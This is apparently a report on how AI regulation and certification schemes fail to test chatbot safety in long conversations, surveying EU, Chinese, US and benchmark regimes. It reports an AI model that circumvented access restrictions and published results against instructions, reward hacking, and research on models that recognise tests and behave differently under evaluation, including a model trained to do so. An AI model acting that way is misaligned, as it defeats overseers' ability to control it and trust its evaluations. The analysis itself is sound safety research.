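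If a company turns somebody else's chatbot into a high-risk system, for example by adapting a general assistant to rank job applicants, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must supply documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, which seems a small requirement for avoiding them.

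The word "known" also makes the rule less useful. A company that has measured failures at turn 60 must disclose them, but if it stopped testing at turn 5, it has no turn-60 failures to disclose and this rule doesn't require it to test further.

### Which draft now covers robustness

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to turn legal requirements into technical ones. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with those legal requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Article 40, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, limits this presumption of conformity to the requirements that the standard covers.

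The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It changes rather little for the clinic, although CEN-CENELEC says in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". The standard covers the company's procedures, so the presumption of conformity doesn't extend to the chatbot's robustness.

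Robustness belongs to a different series, prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft), but published sources conflict on which part covers it. An older entry in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards institute, titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness". A later entry for the same project keeps that title, but its abstract describes a standard on transparency. The *AI trustworthiness framework* from StandICT.eu, an EU-backed initiative that supports standards experts, lists Part 2 as "Transparency". The non-binding robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still refers readers to Part 2.

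DIN's newest entries, *AI trustworthiness framework* and its companion, show that projects for Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness began on 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu also lists Part 4 as "Accuracy". The standards committee has evidently split the old Part 2 in two and given its number to transparency, and the later DIN entry for Part 2 has kept an outdated title. The draft to watch for robustness is therefore prEN 18229-5.

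DIN lists no draft text or abstract for Part 5, so there is no public basis for saying whether it will cover long conversations. The other parts offer few clues. According to DIN's older abstract, Part 2 would set high-level requirements for all sectors and provide a method for adapting them to particular applications. The abstract didn't mention chatbots or any other interactive system, and the committee may have changed its approach since.

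Part 5 may not be ready when the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027. iTeh Standards gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard, a year after the draft went out for comment, and EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, Part 5 would have had to go out for comment by early September 2026 to be usable in time, and the project had only started in August. The committee may move faster because it can draw on work for the old Part 2. If it doesn't, the Commission could fill the gap with its own specifications or with guidelines on Article 15.

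The content of Part 5 will also depend on who writes it. Berendt and colleagues report that large companies dominate the standards committees, while civil society groups often have only observer status. A requirement to test sixty turns would cost providers money, and the patients who would benefit from it are unlikely to sit on those committees.

### What an assessor could ask for

An assessor can seek evidence about long conversations without waiting for Part 5. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and advertising. If the clinic's provider advertises a chatbot that patients can talk to every evening, then long and repeated conversations are part of the intended purpose, and the assessor can reasonably ask how well the chatbot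 performs in them.

The provider might respond by stating in the instructions that conversations shouldn't exceed ten turns. This would be a sound answer if the software enforced the limit. Otherwise, longer conversations would still be foreseeable, and the assessor could cite the product-law definition that mentions the duration of use.

The technical documentation for a high-risk system must show that the system complies and give notified bodies the information they need to assess it. An assessor could therefore ask how long the test conversations were, how many failed and at which turn each first failed. The assessor could also ask how the product shortens old messages and whether the tests continued after it began doing so. Small and medium-sized companies can submit simplified documentation, which notified bodies must accept, so an assessor may get less detail from a start-up than from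 a large provider.

Real patients could also take part in testing before release. The Act allows but does not require providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions, subject to safeguards, and the Omnibus extended this option to medical devices and other products under the Annex I safety laws.

These requirements do not oblige a provider to measure a conversation failure rate. The Act doesn't specify the horizon, the number of test conversations, the simulated user's behaviour or the judge's error rate, and no harmonised standard on robustness does so yet. One provider of a recruitment chatbot could submit results from five-turn tests and another from sixty-turn tests, and both could declare that their products conform. The clinic is somewhat better protected if its chatbot is a medical device, because a notified body can question the provider's choice of tests. If the chatbot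 is not high-risk, the clinic will have to ask for the figures itself, preferably before it signs the contract.

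## Other approval, certification and rating schemes

A provider without an AI Act assessment may instead show the clinic a Chinese safety assessment, an ISO certificate or a good benchmark grade. Most of these are based on single-question tests or audits of the company. Some laws require a message to the user after two or three hours of use, but they don't require anyone to test how the chatbot behaves by then.

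### China's question banks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets unusually specific pass marks. Since 1 November 2025 it has applied to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and it supports the official registration of services that could shape public opinion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

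The provider compiles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including incitement against the state, discrimination, breaches of privacy and harm to health. The assessor draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and people judge the model's answers. A second check of at least 1,000 questions uses keywords, automatic classifiers or similar tools. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

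Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A chatbot that refuses everything therefore fails, which is a strength of the standard. The questions it should answer mostly concern China's political system, culture and history, and subjects such as gender, age and health, so passing would be little evidence that a chatbot will explain a medicine leaflet to a patient.

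The 90% threshold also gives patients weak protection. The bank needs only 20 questions on endangering someone's physical or mental health. For services such as medical information, the standard adds two risks, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, with at least 20 questions each. A bank of 2,000 could therefore have as few as 60 questions on all three risks, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 of them. A chatbot could fail all 30, lose three percentage points and still pass.

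The assessor counts questions, and the standard doesn't require any of them to come late in a conversation. Suppose a chatbot that barely passes gives an unacceptable answer to one in ten such questions, independently each time. A user who asked ten in a row would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of getting at least one unacceptable answer. Few patients would ask ten questions of this kind. If earlier answers affect later ones, the true figure could be higher or lower, and the test can't show which.

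The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a provider can't pass by adding a filter that hides a weak model's answers. But this part of the assessment doesn't cover the finished product that the clinic buys.

The standard does address persistent use elsewhere. Providers must announce that they will take measures, such as suspending the service, against users who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful material or reach a set number of such messages in a day. These measures could stop an attacker well before turn 60, but they wouldn't help a frightened patient whose messages are all innocent. If a service is suitable for minors, it must also let guardians limit how long minors use it.

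After an "important" update, the provider must repeat its safety assessment in-house, and an assessor checks that the records exist. The standard's definitions don't specify which updates are important. A provider that changed only how the software summarises old messages might not count that as a model update.

*Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a translation seller's catalogue entry, lists GB/T 45654 as a "recommended" standard, but the standard's role in registration may give it more force than that label suggests. Still, CSET says in its introduction to the translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid model releases in China.

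### A reminder after two hours

China's newer rules on human-like interaction services are more relevant to the clinic's problem. Five government agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has published a full translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants unless these involve such interaction. A chatbot that only explains leaflets would probably be exempt, but one that comforts patients every evening might be covered.

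Whenever a user spends more than two hours on the service without a break, the provider must remind them of the time. If the provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must also tell the user prominently that the content comes from an AI. Providers may not make emotional dependence a goal of the service or keep a conversation going to stop a user from leaving.

A provider can comply with the two-hour rule by using a timer, without examining any replies from the second hour. In survival analysis terms, a reminder may reduce the number of turns by persuading some users to stop, but it doesn't change the hazard at each turn for those who continue. How much it protects people depends on how many stop, which the rules don't require providers to measure.

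Other duties concern the chatbot's behaviour. When the provider finds that a user is in extreme emotional distress, the service must promptly produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. These duties apply throughout a conversation, so a provider could be in breach if its chatbot's responses to distress weakened as the conversation went on.

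Providers must also carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet authority. They must do this when they launch such a service or add related functions, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover, among other things, how the provider recognises and handles users in extreme situations, the number and ages of its users, and how long they use the service.

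So the assessment records duration only as a fact about users. A provider could report that many people talk for three hours and separately report good results from a test of distress messages sent in new conversations. The rules don't require it to test those messages in the third hour of a conversation. An authority that compared the two figures would have good reason to ask for that test.

The provincial authorities review the reports on paper every year and may inspect a provider on site. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it. Where no other law sets a penalty, authorities can order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service and impose fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health was harmed. Suspension would probably worry a large company much more than the fine.

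The rules set no pass mark or test method. In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that supporting standards still need work. His institute is listed first among the organisations that drafted GB/T 45654. A supporting standard could state at which turns or after how many hours a tester must introduce signs of distress. The rules may matter little to a clinic outside China, because the law firm Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

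Some US states also require reminders during long use. California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, requires companion chatbot operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours of continuing interaction, that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. New York's law on AI companions requires operators to tell users of any age, at least every three hours, that they aren't communicating with a human. Both laws also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

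Neither reminder involves testing the chatbot's replies after three hours. Under SB 243, operators must also report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret without knowing how many users needed a referral. People harmed by a violation can sue, which gives operators a financial reason to look for failures late in a conversation, but a court would hear the case only after the harm had occurred.

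### Certificates and audits for companies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. A certification body audits the organisation's procedures rather than its chatbot. The organisation chooses its own tests and decides which results are acceptable, so the standard specifies neither the number of turns in a test conversation nor a maximum failure rate.

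The auditor can check whether staff ran the tests that the company's own procedures require and dealt with the failures. A company that requires five-turn tests and runs them properly can therefore earn the same certificate as one that requires sixty-turn tests. The clinic would learn more from the test plan and results than from the certificate, and it should check that the certificate's scope includes the team that makes its chatbot.

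Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. These audits could give regulators a better view of how a developer manages its risks. But like any assessment of a model's maker, they don't measure how often the finished chatbot fails.

### Medical-device review in the United States

A chatbot sold in the United States as a treatment for depression would face a more demanding review, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. As in Europe, a companion app marketed only for friendly conversation would normally not need this review.

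FDA reviewers judge the evidence against what the maker claims for its product, and they don't apply a standard number of conversation turns. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed how to evaluate mental-health devices based on generative AI. The agency had not authorised any such devices then.

Clinical studies could supply much of the evidence that the clinic lacks, because real patients would use the product for weeks. If 200 patients each had 30 conversations and one conversation in 1,000 contained a failure, the study would produce 6,000 conversations, about six of them with failures. But someone would have to read the transcripts or check them with a reliable judge to find those failures. A study that measured only whether patients felt less depressed on average could report a success without detecting any of the six failures.

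### AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its tests of computer hardware, also runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, uses 12,000 hidden prompts from twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and specialised advice. Developers can practise on another 12,000 prompts. Automatic evaluators label the answers, and the model receives one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". A model earns the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules, and the other grades depend on how it compares with a set of reference models.

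AILuminate's 0.1% is a share of answers to separate prompts, whereas the clinic's limit of one failure in 1,000 is a share of conversations. A chatbot with a constant hazard of 0.1% per turn would fail in about 5.8% of 60-turn conversations, which is 58 times the clinic's limit. AILuminate's prompts are more dangerous than ordinary messages, so this calculation doesn't predict how often an "Excellent" model would fail at the clinic. But it does mean that the top grade can't substitute for the clinic's claim.

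Given Cisco's comparison of single prompts and conversations, a buyer also can't assume that the model with the better grade will do better in conversation. Because the prompts are hidden, a developer can't easily train its model on the exact questions, which is one advantage over the Chinese method, where providers can build their own question banks. The grade has no legal effect.

### An independent rating of ChatGPT for Teens

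Outsiders can also test a product after its release without waiting for a regulator. A detailed example is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. It assesses the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched on 18 August for users aged 13 to 17, which is a collection of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it, and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

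The testers used 390 prompts for the mental-health test. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific medical or mental-health professional, or a general medical resource. The testers ran the prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what the replies contained.

| Replies to the 201 prompts that included | Before launch | After launch |
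|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Common Sense Media requires 95% on each of five severe harms and found that ChatGPT fell short on three: suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and impaired reality, which covers psychosis and mania. After the launch, the share of replies that included a resource stayed at 88% for suicide and self-harm and rose from 78% to 83% for eating disorders.

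The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts out of 201 and could be due to chance. The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, but the teen settings didn't necessarily cause it. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. It also didn't measure how often its reviewers agreed.

A missing referral is a less serious failure than a dangerous instruction. The testers found that ChatGPT generally did not supply methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and the clinical reviewers judged much of its crisis advice sound. They also found unnecessary referrals in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The "Unacceptable" rating reflects how Common Sense Media scores products. It doesn't average its scores, so strong results elsewhere can't make up for a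 failure on a severe harm.

Some of the assessment's most useful observations come from long conversations. In one, a tester described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended speaking to an adult. An hour into another conversation, about disordered eating, the app asked the tester, who was posing as a teenager, to rate it on the App Store. That request came from the surrounding product, so testing only the model would have missed it.

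But these are individual cases. The published referral rates are broken down by subject, not by turn, so they can't show whether ChatGPT became less likely to offer help as a conversation went on.

The testers did vary conversation length in an experiment on parental alerts. OpenAI offers to notify a linked parent when it detects a high-risk situation. The testers created more than a dozen new free accounts, linked each to a parent and played four teenagers in crisis, who talked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders from the start. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent ever received an alert, though OpenAI aims to send one within an hour.

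In the much longer mental-health tests, which ran for weeks, parents received four alerts. Before the launch, one arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and another three days after it. The two alerts after the launch came within an hour of testing on the relevant subject, but neither gave the time of the conversation. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a teenager's messages are.

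OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors and replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before parents can receive alerts. It then added this requirement to its help centre. Common Sense Media found that some of its test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

OpenAI's explanation could account for the missing alerts on the more recently linked accounts but not on the others, and Common Sense Media doesn't give the number in each group. The theory about accumulated history is less certain than the finding that no alerts arrived, because the new accounts were free, whereas at least some of the accounts that produced alerts were paid, and they had also been linked for longer. To isolate the effect of history, testers could link two sets of accounts of the same type for a week, fill only one set with earlier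 conversations about a crisis, and then send the same disclosure from both. Parents already have reason not to rely on an alert after a first disclosure, especially on the day they link the accounts.

Break reminders were rare as well. The testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch. Both appeared in conversations of more than 150 messages, or about 75 turns if the count includes ChatGPT's replies, and such a conversation took roughly an hour and a half. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they sent close to 400 prompts across different chats. ChatGPT apparently measures the length of a single chat, so a teenager who keeps opening new ones might never see a reminder. A law that requires reminders after a period of continuous use needs to specify whether opening a new chat restarts that period.

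At the pace of these sessions, 150 messages in an hour and a half, a user would have exchanged about 200 messages before the first reminder required by China's two-hour rule. If that count includes both sides' messages, the reminder would come at around turn 100, well past the clinic's horizon of 60 turns.

Teenagers who register as adults may get none of the teen protections. The testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds for seven days and sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about subjects such as middle school and puberty. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. A certificate for ChatGPT for Teens would therefore need to state that it covers only accounts with the teen settings active.

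Common Sense Media has no power to withdraw a product. It called on OpenAI to pause marketing ChatGPT for Teens and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safety features work. Because it is independent, it could publish results that OpenAI might not have published. However, it had to infer from outside how the alerts work, and a later update could make its figures obsolete.

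### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What is assessed, and by whom | Test unit and threshold | Role of conversation length | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654 | Model and safeguards; provider or outside evaluator | Single questions; 90% acceptable answers, plus two limits on refusals | None in the tests | Supports registration |
| China, human-like services | Companion service; provider, with official review | No set unit or threshold | Reminder every two hours; report on usage time | Orders, suspension, fines |
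| ISO/IEC 42001 | Company's management of AI; certification body | Audit; no failure rate | None | Certificate |
| FDA device review | Product with a medical purpose; FDA | Evidence for the maker's claims; no general failure rate | No fixed number of turns | Permission to market |
| California and New York companion laws | No prior assessment of the chatbot | None | Reminder every three hours; in California, for known minors | Legal liability |
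| AILuminate 1.0 | Model; MLCommons | Single prompts; under 0.1% violations for the top grade | None | Published grade |
| Common Sense Media | Finished product; independent testers | Replies to prompts; 95% for severe harms | Varied in the test of parental alerts; no failure rate by turn | Published rating |

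## What these schemes leave untested

None of these schemes requires anyone to hold sixty-turn conversations with a chatbot and record where it fails. That alone wouldn't make their certificates useless to the clinic. Laboratories test only eight samples of a bicycle helmet, and riders trust the rest because the factory makes them all the same way. The clinic could rely on a short test in much the same way if short conversations were a good guide to long ones. The argument that it can't do so has five premises:

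- Whether a chatbot fails at a given turn depends on what came earlier in the conversation.
- The schemes don't require tests as long as the conversations people actually have.
- Good results in short conversations don't predict good results in long ones.
- The model in the test may differ from the product, which has its own system prompt, filters and memory.
- The product changes after the test.

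If these premises hold, a current certificate gives the clinic little reason to rely on a chatbot at turn 60. The chatbot may still be safe at that point, but the certificate isn't evidence that it is. All five premises are open to serious objections.

### Whether earlier messages matter

The best evidence that conversation history affects a chatbot's safety comes from simulated attackers, who drew more and more unsafe replies even as their messages became milder. But most patients aren't attackers, and a large study of ordinary use seems to suggest that testers can ignore the later turns.

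Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method that OpenAI could use to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deception about tool use. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

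But each new reply follows a real conversation, so the result already includes any effect of the earlier messages. Extra turns would only have added some of the new model's own replies to that history. To estimate how much the source of the history matters, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies after GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies after its own. If everything else had matched the live product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

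That error is moderate, so replaying conversations is a promising way to test, but the error doesn't justify asking every test question in a new conversation. The method also doesn't give the clinic a failure rate for whole conversations, because the grader labelled only the final reply. The premise holds, but how much it matters depends on the user, since Zhu and Yuan found little change over 50 turns with cooperative users.

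### Whether general duties already cover long use

A regulator could reply that a scheme doesn't need to specify how many turns to test. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to manage foreseeable risks and monitor their products after release, and it is plainly foreseeable that some patients will write every evening. A fixed number, such as 60, could even do harm, because providers might stop testing there.

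This reply is partly right, since a provider that ignored long conversations might well be in breach. But the duties don't set a test length or a failure rate, and they don't apply to chatbots outside the high-risk class. Monitoring finds a failure only after a patient has received the bad answer, and only if somebody recognises it. A patient who is told the wrong dose at turn 50 may never complain, because she has no reason to doubt it.

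A case from July 2026 supports both sides. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing pre-release tests had not captured. In one task, it spent about an hour finding a way round restrictions on outside access, a step on which earlier models had given up. It then published its results, despite an instruction to post them only internally. A thirty-minute test would have missed this failure. In another case, each action could look acceptable on its own, but the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

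OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and then restored limited access while monitoring whole sequences of actions. It found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs and that training could improve this. It concluded that tests should reflect the length of real use and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

Monitoring helped here because few people had access and OpenAI could pause the model quickly. Patients who were the first to use a chatbot for sixty turns would be worse off. The case concerns long tasks rather than chat, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting gradual release as the solution. Even so, if a leading developer's tests missed such failures, it would be unwise to assume that a general duty will make every provider test for long enough.

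### From short conversations to long ones

Short tests have sometimes been fairly informative. In Salmani and Lewis's fifty-turn attacks, most of the decline happened by turn 6. But even a small later decline could push failures above the clinic's limit of one in 1,000 conversations, and some faults appear only in long inputs.

The Swiss developers of Apertus, a family of openly available models, saw such a fault while training version 1.5. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports the smaller model's scores at successive stages of training on RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts.

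| Stage of training | Score, about 8,000 tokens | Score, about 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on example answers | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| After training on short examples | 83.1% | 18.9% |
| After further training on long examples | 86.8% | 59.5% |

A developer who tested only the shorter texts would have seen a drop of about three points and might have released the model. RULER uses artificial tasks rather than conversations, so a chatbot might not decline in the same way, although the chatbot's input at turn 60 may also be a long text.

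Users of the previous version, Apertus 1.0, found the problem before the developers measured it. Their reports focused on degeneration in long conversations, where the output can collapse into repetition, particularly when people switched between languages. These reports don't provide a failure rate, because nobody counted the conversations that went well, but they revealed a kind of failure that the benchmarks had not measured.

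The team has since added an automatic measure of how often the output repeats the same sequences of words, calculated on answers to a small set of benchmarks of varying difficulty. The measure can detect repetition, but ordinary benchmark questions may not recreate the conditions in which users saw it. A better test would follow a patient who starts in German, asks about her tablets for forty turns and then continues in French. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that manual testing repeatedly uncovers problems their benchmarks miss, including poor instruction following over several turns.

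### The tested model and the finished product

A provider might argue that testing the model alone is cautious, because filters and a careful system prompt should only make the product safer. This is often reasonable for dangerous requests, and China's standard takes the same approach.

Other parts of a product can make it worse, however, as the memory system that missed the nut allergy did. Even a setting can cause a failure. A month before Apertus 1.5 was released, the team gave 15 outside organisations access to the models. About 50 engineers and other experts found problems that internal testing had missed. One company, OnPrem.ai, investigated a fault in how the larger model used external programs. A faulty configuration let the model request information from a program and then invent the answer instead of waiting for it. In a clinic, the model could invent an entry from a patient's prescription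 record. The team fixed the fault by correcting the configuration, so a certificate that covered only the model would have been equally valid before and after the fix.

OpenAI's forecasts had a similar weakness. For one kind of misbehaviour, in which GPT-5.4 exploited a flaw in how training had rewarded it, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test setup and the live product. They had access to OpenAI's own software and data, and an outside certifier would normally have less access.

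The best answer to this premise is to test the finished product through an ordinary account, as GAO and Common Sense Media did. The premise is therefore an argument against certifying models, but not against certification in general.

### Changes after the test

An old result may still be a fair guide after an update. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simple assumption that it would misbehave as often as the previous model. Their forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. Much of GPT-5.4's behaviour had hardly changed.

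Still, the rates for more than half of the 20 kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates also shifted while a single model was in use, often by more than they did when a new model replaced it. The researchers warn that updates to the system prompt and other changes during that time make this comparison hard to interpret. For the clinic, though, the certified failure rate would be out of date whether those updates or a change in users caused the shift.

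An update that improves one result can worsen another. During training, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model's refusal rate on a set of borderline requests rose from 3.6% to 81.5%. Most of the rise came from training the model on which of two answers people or other models preferred. Some of the requests deserved a refusal, so 81.5% isn't the rate of unnecessary refusals. But a clinic that retested only for dangerous advice after such a change could easily miss that its chatbot had stopped explaining medicine leaflets.

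*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) suggests that material retraining could trigger a new compliance review for advanced AI agents. A similar rule for chatbots would help if it also covered changes to the surrounding software.

### Two systems that pass the same test

A more radical objection is that even testing the finished product over sixty turns, and repeating the test after every update, would not be enough, because no finite test of a system's behaviour can establish how it behaves elsewhere. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this as a theorem.

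The probability that a chatbot gives reply *a* depends on the conversation so far, *h*, and may also depend on a signal, *z*, which is anything that hints at a test. This could be a standard phrase in the system prompt or a user who behaves oddly. In symbols, the probability is π(a | h, z). Now take two chatbots that have the same probabilities of every reply in all the tested conversations, but not in other conversations. The probability of a complete test transcript is

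P(transcript) = average over z of [p₁ × π₁ × p₂ × π₂ × …]

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the tester's messages, and π₁, π₂ and so on are those of the chatbot's replies. Every factor is the same for both chatbots, so they produce any given set of test results with the same probability. No method of scoring the transcripts can tell them apart, and repeating the same test a million times wouldn't help.

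Santos-Grueiro assumes that the test covers a finite set of conversations, that some systems can respond to signs of a test, and that there are two systems that match in the tested conversations but differ elsewhere. The proof depends almost entirely on the last assumption. It would hold even if neither chatbot could recognise a test, so a similar theorem applies to helmets, which may have a weak spot that was never struck in testing.

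Engineers usually handle this problem by testing a random sample of the situations that matter. If 1% of patients' conversations would go wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, whatever caused the failures. The theorem is about whether a system follows the intended rules or values in every possible situation. The clinic only needs to know how often the chatbot fails with its own patients, and the theorem doesn't rule out estimating that.

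Random sampling works only if the chatbot responds to a test conversation as it would to the same conversation with a patient. A signal such as *z* can undermine this. To illustrate, Santos-Grueiro simulated software agents crossing a grid with lava squares. In the test layouts, guardrails always marked the bridge. One agent avoided lava everywhere, while the other took a risky shortcut whenever there were few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro had programmed the second agent to behave this way, so the simulation isn't evidence that real systems do. A tester who had removed some guardrails would also have caught the risky behavior.

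In a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to print a "refuse" label when its system prompt announced a test and a "comply" label when it announced normal use. The model did so every time when the system prompts were worded as in training, even for new user requests. It printed the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases when the system prompts were reworded, and only one of those labels was "comply". Ordinary training can therefore make a model respond differently during a test, but here the difference depended on the exact wording of the system prompt and would probably not have lasted in a real product.

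The same work gives a limit on how different the behaviour can be:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between testing and real use in the probability of any kind of reply. I is the amount of information in the model's input about whether it is in a test or in real use. If the input contains no clue, I is zero and the behaviour can't differ. But the clinic's limit is one failure in 1,000 conversations, so even a difference of 0.001 would matter. To guarantee a smaller difference, the value of I would have to be below 0.0000005, on a scale where the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69. No tester could realistically show that a simulated patient gives away so little. The behaviour may still be the same when I is larger, but this formula can't rule out a difference that matters.

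### Evidence that models recognise tests

Current models can often tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on up to 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, with up to five questions about where a transcript came from. The models' AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

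These scores probably overstate how well models recognise tests in ordinary conversation. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. Some of the models' success may also reflect differences in subject matter, since AI agents working on tasks such as programming made up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the tests.

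Models that write out their reasoning sometimes mention a test without being asked. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), such remarks stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. But a model's input can affect its reply without being mentioned in the written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple statistical classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity.

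A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a certifier only if it changes the replies, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias for almost all models. The note was the only difference, so this is good evidence of an effect, but a hidden test contains weaker clues than an explicit note. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' spontaneous remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing such remarks in the reasoning of openly available models changed the answers little or not at all.

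These findings can all be true, because noticing a test and acting on it are different abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which ability the researchers measured. None of this work shows how recognition changes over sixty turns. A simulated user who produces a new fallacy at every turn might well become easier to recognise as the conversation goes on, which would make the later results less reliable than the earlier ones. The error could make a model look either better or worse than it is, since a model might behave worse in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences.

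### What better tests can repair

Cost is the main obstacle to testing longer conversations, testing the finished product and repeating the tests. Better tests can also give models fewer clues that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues used the openings of real conversations, the models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as they did in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Outside assessors could do something similar without a provider's private records, because forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were weaker than those based on private records but still informative.

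Replayed conversations contain their own clue that the model is being tested. The earlier replies come from another model, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models can detect inserted or edited replies more often than chance. A tester can avoid this by starting each conversation from the beginning with a simulated user, but that user then has to stay convincing for sixty turns. Using both methods would at least show whether the failure rate depends on the method.

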